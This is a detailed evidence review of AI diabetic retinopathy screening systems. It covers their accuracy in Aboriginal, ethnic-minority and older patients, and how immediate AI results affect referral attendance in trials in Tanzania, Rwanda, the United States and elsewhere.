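Automatic referral is the safest policy, and it would have been efficient in Montreal. Eight of the 15 patients with inconclusive results had referable disease, about the same proportion as among the patients CARA flagged (28 of 51). Antaki and colleagues estimate that in a program screening 5,000 patients a year, examining the inconclusive cases would cost 76,765 Canadian dollars. That is 22% of the total cost of AI screening, which would still be well below the cost of sending everyone to an ophthalmologist.

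In Karlsburg the same policy would overwhelm the eye clinic. IDx-DR gave no grade to 320 patients, more than twice the 152 it graded as having moderate or severe disease. Having a person check rejected photographs first, as the Thai team decided to do, helps only if the software rejects photographs that a person can read. This check would have resolved more than half of SELENA+'s rejections in the Pilbara, but fewer than one in five of IDx-DR's in Karlsburg. Pupil-dilating drops and a second attempt would probably have prevented many more referrals there than this check.

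The referrals that remain are often useful for reasons other than diabetes. In the handheld-camera study, examining the eyes with unreadable photographs revealed 37 that needed urgent cataract surgery. In Scotland, when photographs fail, the screening programme's own staff examine the patient with a slit lamp. This suits people like the 28% whose photographs failed again at the next screening, because they need a yearly examination that does not depend on a camera.

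## Accuracy in Indigenous patients: population, camera or algorithm

Scheetz and colleagues found that their software correctly cleared 91.5% of people without referable disease at two Melbourne endocrinology clinics, but only 70.0% at three Aboriginal Medical Service clinics in Perth. The cause matters to any service considering such a system. If the software misclassifies healthy Aboriginal retinas, its developers need to retrain it. If the lower rate came from one camera, or from the kind of patient who visits one clinic, a service could avoid the problem by testing its own equipment on its own patients.

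The 70.0% is a rough estimate, based on 21 of 30 people. The published confidence interval starts at 4.86%, which must be a misprint, and an exact calculation gives 51% to 85%. The researchers inferred Indigenous status from the clinic each patient attended, so some of the endocrinology patients may have been Indigenous.

### What each explanation predicts

The developers trained the software entirely on photographs of Chinese adults. A network trained on one population may treat normal features of another as signs of disease. The most obvious such feature is the pigment behind the retina, which sets the background colour of the photograph and so affects how strongly a haemorrhage or a harmless reflection stands out. Scheetz and colleagues mention both the training data and pigmentation as possible explanations, along with poorer photographs of older patients. The camera, the type of clinic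 and chance could also have contributed.

| Explanation | Expected pattern of false alarms |
|---|---|
| Training only on Chinese photographs | High in all groups unlike the training population, including white Australians |
| Retinal pigmentation | High at all three Aboriginal clinics, whatever the camera |
| Camera | High only in East Perth, the one site with a Topcon |
| Age and cataract | High wherever patients are older, mostly on poor photographs |
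| Type of clinic | High in East Perth, a walk-in eye clinic, among people with other eye disease or retinopathy just below the referral threshold |
| Chance | No consistent pattern, and no repeat in later studies |

The test on stored photographs is evidence against the broadest version of the training explanation, that an algorithm trained on Chinese photographs will produce many false alarms in everyone else. Specificity in that test was 98.5% across Malays, white Australians and Indigenous Australians, none of whom resembled the training population.

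### Where the nine false alarms came from

The paper does not list false alarms by site, but they can be worked out from its results by camera and type of clinic. The cameras' specificities correspond to 78 of 86 people correctly cleared on the Canon, 64 of 70 on the Digital Retinography System (DRS) and 8 of 15 on the Topcon. Only Box Hill used the Canon and only East Perth used the Topcon, so Box Hill had eight false alarms and East Perth had seven. The two endocrinology clinics, Box Hill and St Vincent's, had 12 between them, so St Vincent's had four. The remaining two came from Maddington and Mirrabooka, the Aboriginal service's general practices.

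| Site | Camera | People without referable DR | False alarms | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Hill, endocrinology | Canon | 86 | 8 | 90.7% |
| St Vincent's, endocrinology | DRS | 55 | 4 | 92.7% |
| Maddington and Mirrabooka, Aboriginal general practices | DRS | 15 | 2 | 86.7% |
| East Perth, Aboriginal walk-in eye clinic | Topcon | 15 | 7 | 53.3% |

This reconstruction relies on percentages that imply 21 people at the Aboriginal clinics had referable disease, but the paper's table of patient characteristics lists 19. Moving two people between groups would not change the pattern.

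Most of the gap in specificity between the two kinds of service comes from East Perth, which had seven false alarms, while the other two Aboriginal clinics had two combined. If East Perth had also had two, specificity at the Aboriginal service would have been 86.7%, and the gap would have shrunk from 21.5 percentage points to about five.

East Perth's result is unlikely to be due to chance. If all four rows had the same true specificity, East Perth would have seven or more of the 21 false alarms only about once in 2,000 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because East Perth was singled out only after the results were known. The evidence for a difference within the Aboriginal service is weaker, since a split as uneven as seven and two, in groups of 15, would occur by chance about one time in nine.

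### Testing the researchers' doubts about the camera

Scheetz and colleagues think the camera is less likely to be the cause. In the earlier test on stored photographs, their software's AUC was lowest for Indigenous Australians, whose photographs were taken with a Canon, so the Topcon did not cause that result.

The argument shows that the software may have a small weakness with Indigenous patients on any camera, but not that this weakness is large enough to explain the 70.0% specificity. The overall false-alarm rate in the stored photographs was 1.5%. If Indigenous people had supplied only one in 20 of the healthy eyes, a 30% false-alarm rate among them would have accounted for the entire 1.5%. The AUC also reflects how well the software recognises disease, so a lower value does not necessarily mean more false alarms.

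The DRS camera allows a more direct check because both kinds of service used it. With that camera, specificity was 92.7% at St Vincent's and 86.7% at the two Aboriginal general practices. Chance would produce a difference that large more often than not. But the comparison included only 15 Aboriginal patients, so the true specificity for them could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. These figures are no good evidence of a population effect, but a sample this small could easily fail to show one.

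East Perth's poor result could come from its camera, its patients or both. The clinic photographed every patient with a Topcon camera and no other site used one, so no analysis of this study can separate the two effects. Topcon photographs were not new to the software, since the developers' Chinese collection included them.

There are good reasons to think the patient population also contributed to the false positives. Many people at a walk-in eye clinic have other eye conditions that software can mistake for retinopathy. More than half of the people photographed in East Perth had referable disease, so many of the others probably had retinopathy just below the English threshold. The 2017 pilot showed that such patients are easy to flag by mistake.

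Photograph quality probably contributed too. The Aboriginal service's patients were older, with a median age of 62, compared with 51 at Box Hill and 46 at St Vincent's. Scheetz and colleagues report that many of the misclassified photographs were poor, with shadows from eyelashes or irregularities in the lens. Rejected photographs counted as positive results in the study, so some of the nine false alarms may be rejections rather than healthy retinas that the software classified as diseased.

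### Google's system on photographs from Perth

Chia and colleagues tested different software under similar conditions. They used 1,682 photographs of 864 Aboriginal patients with diabetes, one per eye, from the records of one Aboriginal community-controlled health service in Perth. Staff there took the photographs between July 2013 and October 2020, without dilating drops, on a Topcon Maestro. East Perth's camera was also a Maestro. Chia and colleagues thank Derbarl Yerrigan Health Service, which runs the three clinics in Scheetz and colleagues' study, for technical and logistical support. The photographs therefore probably came from that service, and some may show patients from that study.

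The software was a version of Google's ARDA trained on 2.3 million photographs, with cut-offs fixed before the study began. Three American retina specialists set the reference standard. Each first graded every photograph alone. When they disagreed, they took turns reviewing the photograph and reading each other's comments until they agreed. As a benchmark for the software, one retina specialist from a pool of seven graded the same photographs without consulting colleagues. Like the software, that specialist saw only the photograph.

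| Disease to detect | | ARDA (95% interval) | Retina specialist (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild | Sensitivity | 98.0% (96.5–99.4%) | 87.1% (83.6–90.6%) |
| | Specificity | 95.1% (93.6–96.4%) | 97.0% (95.9–98.0%) |
| Vision-threatening | Sensitivity | 96.2% (93.4–98.6%) | 84.4% (79.7–89.2%) |
| | Specificity | 95.8% (94.6–96.9%) | 97.8% (96.9–98.6%) |

ARDA missed far less disease than the specialist and raised slightly more false alarms. Its misses were mostly borderline. It missed seven eyes with more than mild disease, but graded all seven as mild, and the specialist gave four of them the same grade. It also missed vision-threatening disease in eight eyes, six of which had macular oedema, but still graded seven of the eight as severe enough to refer.

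In ten eyes, ARDA reported proliferative disease where the panel had found no retinopathy. Nine of these eyes had another condition that needed a referral, such as a blocked retinal vein or a swollen optic disc. Flagging those nine was useful, but they count as false positives in a study that measures only diabetic retinopathy. Such flags should be more common at a walk-in eye clinic, which makes it more plausible that East Perth's patients contributed to the low specificity there.

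### How far Chia's figures can be compared with Scheetz's

The two studies measured specificity differently, so their figures of 95.1% and 70.0% are not directly comparable. Chia and colleagues left out 321 photographs (19.1%) that the software, the specialist or the panel could not read. Scheetz and colleagues counted the software's rejections as positive results. When Chia and colleagues did the same, ARDA's specificity was 91.7%.

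That figure also describes eyes, whereas Scheetz and colleagues counted people, who can be wrongly flagged because of either eye. If the software wrongly flags 8.3% of eyes, it will wrongly flag between 8.3% and 15.9% of people with two healthy eyes, depending on how often it flags both eyes of the same person. ARDA's specificity per person would therefore be between 84% and 92%. The Aboriginal service's 70.0% is still lower, but the upper end of its confidence interval, 85%, is just inside that range.

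The referral thresholds also differ. Chia and colleagues counted moderate retinopathy as referable. In their study, 260 eyes had moderate disease and only 39 had mild disease, so mild cases made up just 3.5% of the eyes that ARDA should have cleared. Scheetz and colleagues' software had the harder task of meeting the higher English threshold. Under that threshold, some of the 260 eyes would have moved into the group to be cleared, and many of ARDA's correct flags would have become false alarms.

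Google paid for the study and helped design it, analyse it and approve it for publication. Four of the seven authors worked for Google and owned stock in its parent company, and the graders used Google's labelling software. These ties make an independent test of ARDA more valuable, though they don't make the results wrong.

### Three systems in the Pilbara

*A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy* provides such a test. ARDA, RetCAD (from the Dutch company Thirona) and SELENA+ (from EyRIS in Singapore) read the same photographs of 94 people who attended a mobile screening service in 2024. Sixty-six (70%) were First Nations Australians. The companies supplied the software free but had no part in the design or analysis. The Perth ophthalmologist Angus Turner worked on this study and those by Chia and by Scheetz, so the teams were not entirely separate.

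Two ophthalmologists graded the photographs, and a retinal specialist settled their disagreements. They found moderate or worse retinopathy in 39 photographs from 23 people. The figures below are per photograph and exclude any photographs that the graders or the system being assessed could not read.

| System | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ARDA | 100% (91.0–100%) | 94.8% (89.7–97.5%) |
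| RetCAD | 97.4% (86.5–99.5%) | 97.0% (92.6–98.8%) |
| SELENA+ | 91.7% (78.2–97.1%) | 80.8% (73.0–86.7%) |

ARDA's specificity was almost identical to its result in Perth, in a study that Google did not control. The sensitivities are less certain than the intervals suggest, because two eyes of one person are not independent. Counted by person, ARDA and RetCAD both found all 23 people with referable disease, but a sample that small is also compatible with a true sensitivity of about 86%. ARDA flagged 12 of 13 eyes with severe or proliferative disease and RetCAD flagged 11 of 12, which is too few eyes to show that either is reliable for the most urgent cases.

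SELENA+ made significantly more errors than ARDA or RetCAD. It raised about 24 false alarms in 125 photographs, while ARDA raised seven and RetCAD four, each in slightly more photographs. The researchers suggest ethnic bias, since the developers trained SELENA+ on photographs from Singapore's screening programme, which come largely from Chinese patients. Scheetz and colleagues give the same explanation for their own system.

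Two other results in the paper fit poorly with ethnic bias. All three systems were at least as accurate in the First Nations participants as in the whole group. Bias against First Nations patients should have made SELENA+ less accurate for them. This comparison is rough, because only 28 participants were not First Nations and they had just two cases of referable disease. An earlier test of SELENA+ on 4,504 photographs from Zambia also found a specificity of 89.0%. Zambians differ greatly from Singapore's population too, yet the software had a lower false-positive rate there than in the Pilbara. The Pilbara result could be explained just as well by how the software handles photographs from this camera or of undilated pupils.

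### What the Western Australian studies rule out

Retinal pigmentation does not prevent accurate AI screening in Aboriginal patients. ARDA had high sensitivity and specificity in both Perth and the Pilbara, as did RetCAD in the Pilbara. The Topcon Maestro does not inevitably cause false alarms either, since Chia and colleagues' Perth photographs came from a Maestro and the Pilbara photographs came from its successor, the Maestro 2. Poor accuracy with that camera must also involve something else, such as the software, the patients or how staff took the photographs.

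Developers also do not necessarily need training photographs from Indigenous Australians. The Pilbara researchers say ARDA's original training photographs came from the United States and India. *Automated Multi-Lesion Detection for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy in Indigenous Health Care* (2015) offers some support from much older software, trained on 1,014 photographs from an eye hospital in São Paulo and tested on patients of an Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health centre in Inala, Queensland. The software found every case with bright lesions such as exudates, with a specificity of 88.9%, but only 67% of cases with red lesions alone. This weakness may have come from the early method rather than the Brazilian photographs.

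The studies cannot rule out a problem specific to Scheetz and colleagues' software. ARDA worked well on Aboriginal patients' photographs, but another system may have learned different features. The lower AUC on stored photographs gives this possibility some support. But the false alarms were concentrated in East Perth, which suggests that most of the gap came from that clinic's patients, photographs or camera, though population may also have had a smaller effect.

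Running the software on the photographs that Chia and colleagues used would be fairly cheap and could settle much of this question. If it raised many false alarms where ARDA raised few, the software would be at fault. If it did well, the patients or photographs in East Perth would be the more likely cause.

### Eight systems in north-east London

Small studies in Western Australia cannot measure differences between groups of patients precisely. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, is large enough to do so, although it included no Indigenous group. It compared eight systems on photographs from 201,438 visits to a screening programme in north-east London. About 32% of the visits were by white patients, 17% by Black patients and 39% by South Asian patients. The researchers had no commercial interest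 in any of the systems, and the companies never saw the human grades.

They conclude that the systems performed equitably across ethnic groups. This is a fair summary for pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, where each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. Sensitivity for all referable disease varied more, because that category includes many people with mild retinopathy and signs of macular oedema, whom the systems missed more often. The table shows five of the eight systems. False alarms are the share of visits without referable disease that the system flagged, including those where it could not process the photographs.

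| System | Sensitivity, white patients | Sensitivity, Black patients | False alarms, white patients | False alarms, Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 70.5% | 69.3% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 54.4% | 37.8% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 32.5% | 23.6% |

EyeArt and MONA raised more false alarms in Black patients, while DRISTi and Retmarker raised more in white patients. How a system responds to pigmentation seems to depend on how its developers built and trained it, since all the systems should have raised more false alarms in the same group if darker retinas were simply harder to read. Results from one system are therefore weak evidence of how another will perform.

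DRISTi and Retmarker were also about seven percentage points less sensitive to referable disease in Black patients than in white patients. Combined with their fewer false alarms in Black patients, this looks like the effect of a stricter cut-off. EyeArt had slightly higher sensitivity and many more false alarms in Black patients, as if its cut-off were looser for them. The manufacturers had set one cut-off for everyone, but if a whole group's scores shift, the effect is the same as moving the cut-off for that group.

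In Scheetz and colleagues' study, the AI had high sensitivity but raised many false alarms at the Aboriginal service. Such a shift could explain this, but the numbers are too small to tell. If it does, a stricter cut-off for that clinic might remove many of the false alarms, at some risk of missing disease.

### Age in the English results

For most of the systems, age affected false alarms more than ethnicity did. EyeArt's false-alarm rate was 32.4% in patients aged 30 to 44 and 56.2% in those aged 75 and over, while DRISTi's was 25.4% and 66.4%. Human graders also did less well with older patients. In London records covering more than eight years, the graders who read the photographs first correctly referred 99.4% of patients under 30 with active proliferative disease, but only 91.7% of those aged 75 and over.

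These results roughly indicate how much age could have contributed in Perth. The median age was 62 at the Aboriginal service, and 51 and 46 at the endocrinology clinics. For seven of the eight systems, the false alarm rate was one to eight percentage points higher in English patients aged 60 to 74 than in those aged 45 to 59. For DRISTi, it was 15 points higher. An effect of that size could account for part of the 21.5-point gap, but probably not most of it. Age may matter more without dilating drops, which all the English patients received and the Perth patients did not.

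Rudnicka and colleagues also invited the makers of ARDA, RetCAD, SELENA+ and Eyetelligence (the former name of Scheetz and colleagues' system), but none took part. The largest independent comparison of performance across ethnic groups therefore omits the systems with the most evidence from First Nations Australians.

### Evidence from other Australian and Indigenous populations

Studies in mixed populations do not always report accuracy separately for Indigenous patients. In *Development and validation of a deep learning system* (2025), Daley, Wang and colleagues tested a system that reads both photographs and OCT scans in 748 people from hospital diabetes clinics and a general practice in a multi-ethnic Australian community. For vision-threatening disease, sensitivity was 92.7% and specificity 95.5%. The abstract gives only combined results for all patients, which does not establish whether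 accuracy was the same in Aboriginal patients. The Pilbara paper also cites a test of the DAPHNE system on 393 photographs from First Nations people in remote Australia. That test measured how well the system detected any retinopathy and proliferative disease, but neither is the usual threshold for referral.

Toku Eyes, a company in Auckland, New Zealand, developed its THEIA system largely from the records of two local screening programmes. In NZ Optics' *High achieving DR screening tool*, co-developer Ehsan Vaghefi claims that THEIA is the only such AI tool to have included Māori and Pasifika people in both training and validation. The first version had a sensitivity of 94% to 95% but a specificity of only 61% to 63% for sight-threatening disease, so including local patients did not at first prevent false alarms.

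Vaghefi, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy*, tested an improved version on 900 patients from an Auckland hospital service and a provincial optometry practice. It flagged all 243 people with referable disease and wrongly flagged 11 of the other 657, a specificity of 98.3%. In five of those 11, it mistook hard drusen for exudates. The researchers, who included Toku Eyes staff, left out two patients with heavily treated proliferative disease and one with too few photographs. They also randomly removed some of the patients without referable disease to reduce the graders' work.

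The main results compare the two clinics, not ethnic groups. The software missed nobody with referable disease, so it missed no Māori patients with it, but the strength of the evidence for Māori patients depends on how many of the 243 were Māori. Separate counts for Māori and Pasifika patients would show this, and whether either group had a disproportionate share of the 11 false alarms.

No published study appears to have measured AI accuracy specifically in American Indian or Alaska Native patients, although the US Indian Health Service has run remote eye screening since 2000. Its data, such as those in *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, show how common retinopathy is and how often photographs fail, but not how software would grade the photographs. None of these studies gives an accuracy figure for First Nations people in Canada or for the Indigenous peoples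 of Brazil. Researchers trained the software tested in Queensland on photographs from São Paulo, but those came from hospital patients in Brazil's largest city and are little evidence of accuracy in Indigenous communities elsewhere in the country.

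## From a positive result to an eye examination

Screening protects sight only if the people it flags see an eye specialist. A patient with a positive result has to understand the result, get an appointment, travel to it and start any treatment the specialist recommends. Referral completion is the share of people referred after screening who attend the eye examination within a stated time. In studies of AI screening, it has ranged from 14.5% to 89.1%, so it can matter more than the choice of software.

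### How losses multiply

Suppose 100 people with referable DR visit a clinic that has a camera, and 90 of them agree to a photograph. The software flags 83.7% of those 90, the sensitivity Joseph and colleagues measured in Australian clinics. Of those flagged, 60% attend an eye examination, and 90% of those who attend start the treatment or closer monitoring the specialist advises. All of these percentages except the sensitivity are illustrative. The other two columns each change one percentage.

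| | Starting case | Perfect software | 80% attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have referable DR | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agree to a photograph | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Flagged by the software | 75 | 90 | 75 |
| Attend the examination | 45 | 54 | 60 |
| Start treatment or monitoring | 41 | 49 | 54 |

Perfect software would bring eight more people into care. Raising attendance from 60% to 80% with the same software would bring in 13 more. The multiplication simplifies by treating the steps as independent. Software detects advanced disease more easily, and people who have it may also be more likely to attend because their sight has begun to fail. If so, the people who don't reach care would tend to have milder disease.

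### Nine known attendances among 28 referrals

The 60% attendance in the example is also the figure that Scheetz and colleagues published for Melbourne and Perth. Of the 28 people referred, they reached 15 by telephone, and nine of those had attended. Attendance among all 28 could be anywhere from 32%, if none of the other 13 attended, to 79%, if all of them did. If those 13 were half as likely to attend as the people reached, attendance was about 46%.

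With only 15 people answering, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 84%. The nine attendances were also self-reported. Checking the appointment records of local optometrists and hospitals would have corrected errors of memory and covered many of the people who did not answer the phone.

Follow-up was lower in another Australian study, which was done in primary care and is cited in *From Algorithm to Care*, an article on AI screening for glaucoma. Of the participants advised to seek further assessment, 37.5% reported seeing an eye-care provider.

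### Seventy-six positive results in an Israeli clinic

Gil and colleagues followed patients from an endocrinology clinic to the retina clinic at the same institution. An operator with no eye-care background photographed 256 adults without dilating drops. AEYE-DS gave a definite result for 245 and flagged 76. A physician counselled these 76 patients, and an automated system referred them for an examination.

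Only 34 of the 76 (45%) had that examination at the institution's retina clinic. The study did not record examinations elsewhere, so 45% is a minimum. Four of the 34 needed laser treatment or injections into the eye. At the same rate, about five of the other 42 would need treatment, but the number may be lower because people with worse eyes may have been more willing to attend.

The software flagged 31% of the people who got a result, a high share for a group with no previously reported retinopathy. If it was as accurate as in its maker's trial, about a quarter of those with a result had referable disease. If not, it gave more false positives than in that trial.

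The study cannot show how much disease the software missed, because none of the 169 people it cleared was referred for a confirmatory examination. Suppose 40 of the 76 flagged patients had referable disease. Sensitivity would then be 100% if none of the 169 had it, 80% if 10 did and 67% if 20 did. The published results would be the same in every case. Examining a random sample of the cleared patients would have allowed an estimate of sensitivity.

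### The Tanzanian trial

In northern Tanzania, a team from the eye department of Kilimanjaro Christian Medical Centre used to photograph patients at diabetes clinics and take the pictures back to the hospital for a trainee ophthalmologist to grade. Patients received the result by text message or telephone, usually a few weeks later. Only 42% of those referred for potentially sight-threatening disease came to the hospital. *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a randomised trial testing whether more referred patients would come if they received an immediate AI result.

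The trial was open to adults with diabetes who were not already attending the eye clinic and had not had a diabetic eye examination in the past year. Staff gave everyone dilating drops, waited 30 minutes and took two photographs of each eye. Sealed envelopes determined whether each patient got the AI result or the usual service. For the AI group, the researchers chose SELENA+, the only product they found that had regulatory approval, worked offline, accepted pictures from different cameras and had evidence from an African population.

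In the AI group, a member of the screening team explained the result face to face straight away. In the other group, a trainee graded the photographs, and patients received the result and counselling by telephone, typically two to four weeks later. Staff used the same script for both groups. It explained what retinopathy is, how it can damage sight, how the referral works, and that safe and effective treatments exist.

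Graders from the English screening programme read all the photographs to establish who had referable disease. They counted a patient as referable if the photographs showed pre-proliferative retinopathy or worse, showed signs of disease at the macula, or could not be read. The research assistant who recorded attendance at the eye clinic did not know which group each patient was in.

The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports results for 2,378 people screened across 24 hospitals. Among those with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group attended the specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the usual-service group. That is about one extra attendance for every six people with referable disease. Those who attended took an average of 10.9 days to do so in the AI group and 36.9 days in the usual-service group.

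### What changed besides the reader

The AI and usual-service groups differed in more than how the photographs were read. Patients in the AI group got their results weeks earlier and in person, where they could ask questions. Cleland and colleagues also note that some patients, particularly older and poorer people, have little or no phone access. The usual service may never have been able to give these patients their results.

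The eight-week limit also favoured the AI group. It ran from the day of screening, so patients who heard their result after two to four weeks had only four to six weeks left to attend. The researchers chose eight weeks because a shorter limit would have favoured the AI group even more. The delay in results also explains much of the difference in speed. If results took two to four weeks, the usual-service patients who attended did so about nine to 23 days after hearing theirs, which at the lower end is no slower than the AI group.

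Differences in accuracy could also have contributed, because the percentages include people whose referable disease was missed by the trainee or the software and who therefore had no referral to act on. If the trainees missed more disease than SELENA+, attendance in their group would have been lower. But accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole gap. SELENA+ had a sensitivity of 92% in an earlier Zambian test. If it did equally well here, and people in both groups were equally likely to act on a referral, the trainees would have to have missed more than half of the disease to account for the whole gap.

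The trial is therefore good evidence for combining AI grading with the same-day, in-person counselling it makes possible. A trained grader on site might achieve the same, but Tanzania has few such graders. The trial was too small to show whether more patients started treatment or kept their sight. Nearly two-thirds of patients with referable disease in the AI group still did not attend within eight weeks. Tanzania's Ministry of Health, which collaborated on the study, has committed to using AI in screening programmes in several regions.

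### A shorter delay in Rwanda

An earlier Rwandan trial, known as RAIDERS, came closer to isolating the effect of speed. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that researchers screened 827 people with diabetes and randomised only the 275 whom the AI judged referable. Half received that result immediately, while the others waited for human graders to read their photographs. Because the AI had selected everyone in both groups, differences in how much disease was detected could not affect the comparison, as they could in Tanzania.

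In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026), patients in the delayed group waited three to five days before hearing by text message and telephone. Within 12 months, 51.5% of the immediate group (70 of 136) had attended, against 39.6% of the delayed group (55 of 139). The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the confidence interval includes effects close to zero.

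Other papers describe this result as a 30% increase in attendance, which is relative to the delayed group's 39.6%. The absolute gain was 12 percentage points, or about one extra attendance for every eight people referred. The effect of speed alone would be even smaller if the human graders cleared some of the patients whom the software had flagged, because those patients would have had no reason to attend.

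The gain was larger (18 points) in Tanzania, where the usual result took weeks instead of days. This fits the idea that fewer patients attend after longer delays, but it is weak evidence because the two trials allowed different lengths of time for attendance and used different denominators.

### Young people with diabetes in the United States

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports the ACCESS trial, which randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21 at an academic children's diabetes centre. The AI group had an immediate IDx-DR examination. The comparison group received a referral to an eye-care provider and scripted advice on why the check was important. In the trial's main result, described earlier, the AI photograph counts as an eye examination.

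Of the 25 young people whose AI result was positive, 16 (64%) completed their referral by seeing an eye-care provider within six months, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to immediate results and education.

The two percentages, however, describe people in different situations. The 25 had just heard that the software had found signs of disease, while the 82 had heard only that they were due for a check. Randomisation made the full groups comparable, but it did not make these 25 comparable with the 82. Across the full groups, nearly the same share saw an eye-care provider: 16 of 81 young people after a positive AI result and 18 of 82 after a routine referral. The software mainly changed which young people went, and none of the 18 in the comparison group turned out to have diabetic eye disease.

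Many of the AI group's visits were unnecessary too. A retina specialist who reviewed the AI photographs put the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%. Those figures are consistent with ten people with disease and 15 false alarms among the 25 positive results. IDx-DR was not authorised for people this young. One of the trial's authors, Michael Abràmoff, is a director of and investor in the software's manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics.

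People who did not follow up a positive result were more likely to be Black or to have Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Only nine people did not follow up, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

### African American patients at Johns Hopkins

Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, looked at race and insurance in the records of a much larger group, 3,745 adults with diabetes. Primary care providers had referred 3,352 of them to the Wilmer Eye Institute at Johns Hopkins in the usual way, and an AI system had referred the other 393 after a positive or inconclusive result. The researchers adjusted for social and clinical differences and found that AI screening was associated with more African American patients coming to eye care (p = 0.02). They call the analysis exploratory and advise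 caution.

Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) gives the shares behind this result, with African Americans making up 64.9% of the AI group and 44.4% of the other group. This difference does not establish the press release's claim that African American patients were more likely to receive a referral when the clinic used AI, because it could also arise if the clinics with AI cameras had more African American patients. The adjustment should remove some of this effect, but only as far as the records captured the differences between clinics and their patients.

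The study may also not have been able to measure attendance. According to the abstract, the 3,745 people were referred to the institute, but according to the press release, they visited it. If the data include only people who visited, they cannot be used to calculate a completion rate for any group.

The study can't support conclusions about patients on Medicaid, because it included only about three in the AI group (0.8%) and 20 in the other group (0.6%). These numbers were too small to detect any effect of Medicaid coverage on attendance, although the press release reports that there was none.

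### Six earlier comparisons

Leigh and colleagues searched for studies published up to February 2025 that compared attendance with and without AI. They found six, including the Rwandan and ACCESS trials. The table adds the later Tanzanian result.

| Place | What the comparison group received | Time allowed | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | Human grading, result by telephone after weeks | 8 weeks | 35.9% | 18.2% |
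| Rwanda | Human grading, result after 3–5 days | 12 months | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| US, young people (ACCESS) | Routine referral without screening | 6 months | 64% | 22% |
| US, adult primary care | Routine referral without screening | 12 months | 55.4% | 18.7% |
| US, remote screening programme | Human grading | 90 days | 35.5% | 12.0% |
| China | Human grading | 2 weeks | 77.8% | 58.4% |
| Thailand | Human grading | Not stated | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% |

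Leigh and colleagues pooled the six studies and estimate that people referred after AI screening were 1.89 times as likely to attend (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The six results differ so much that the average poorly predicts the result at any one clinic. They attribute about 92% of the variation to real differences between the studies and rate the certainty of the evidence as low.

The pooled absolute gain was 24 percentage points, or about one more completed referral for every four patients referred. Leigh and colleagues give this as one more for every four patients screened, but the percentages apply to patients referred. In a clinic that refers one patient in ten, it would take about 40 screenings to gain one more completed referral.

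The two largest gains, 37 and 42 points, came from the studies in which AI replaced routine referral. Both compared people who knew they had a positive result with people who had not been screened, so they overstate what AI would add to a service that already photographs its patients. The gains over human grading were 12 to 24 points. None of the observational studies adequately controlled for other differences between its groups, and some gave extra help only to the patients screened by AI. The review reports the Thai study's control figure as 70.9% in one place and 77.3% in another, so that study's gain is either 18 points or 12.

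Attendance rates also depend on how long patients are followed. In the American primary care study, 32.6% of AI-screened patients had attended after three months and 55.4% after a year. A clinic that reported attendance at twelve months would seem to do much better than one that stopped counting at eight weeks, even if their patients behaved identically. For someone with proliferative disease, attendance after 11 months may come too late to prevent a bleed or a detached retina.

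### Why an immediate result might help

A clinic that gives the result on the day of screening does not need a working telephone number or a reply to a letter to reach the patient. Staff can also correct misunderstandings, including the belief that good eyesight means healthy eyes. In Tanzania, Cleland and colleagues interviewed 300 people with diabetes and found that those who understood that retinopathy was treatable, and who knew where the hospital was, were more likely to have followed up a referral. Staff can explain both in a short conversation.

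T. Y. Alvin Liu, who led the Johns Hopkins study, argues that patients are more convinced they need care when they have a positive result and clear instructions than when they are asked to attend in case something is wrong. This could explain why AI screening produced larger gains when it replaced routine referrals than when it replaced human graders, whose patients also eventually learned their results.

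Giving people their results immediately does not always lead them to have an eye examination. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Chauhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes the screening of 390 people aged 60 and over in Punjab, India, at a community health centre and in their homes. Participants received an AI report with their result and a referral recommendation. The software's results led to 159 referrals to the district hospital, some because the photographs were unreadable, but a month later only 23 people (14.5%) had gone for an eye examination.

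The study took place in 2021 and 2022, when COVID-19 had closed some health facilities and people were avoiding hospitals, so attendance in normal times would probably be higher. Participants and health workers also described obstacles largely unrelated to the pandemic. Many participants knew little about retinopathy, could not easily reach the hospital or afford the visit, or saw no need to go.

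Chauhan and colleagues found no significant difference in age, sex, education, income or previous eye care between those who attended and those who did not. With only 23 attenders, the study could have missed sizeable differences. For instance, 35% of attenders had no formal education, compared with 53% of non-attenders.

### Booking, reminders and an examiner nearby

Patients in Melbourne and Perth most often said they did not go because they forgot, a problem that booking appointments for patients and reminding them can address. In the American primary care study, staff telephoned patients within two weeks of screening to book the appointment. In the Thai study, the AI platform sent automatic text reminders. Both studies found higher attendance in the AI group, but neither shows how much of the difference came from this help and how much from the software.

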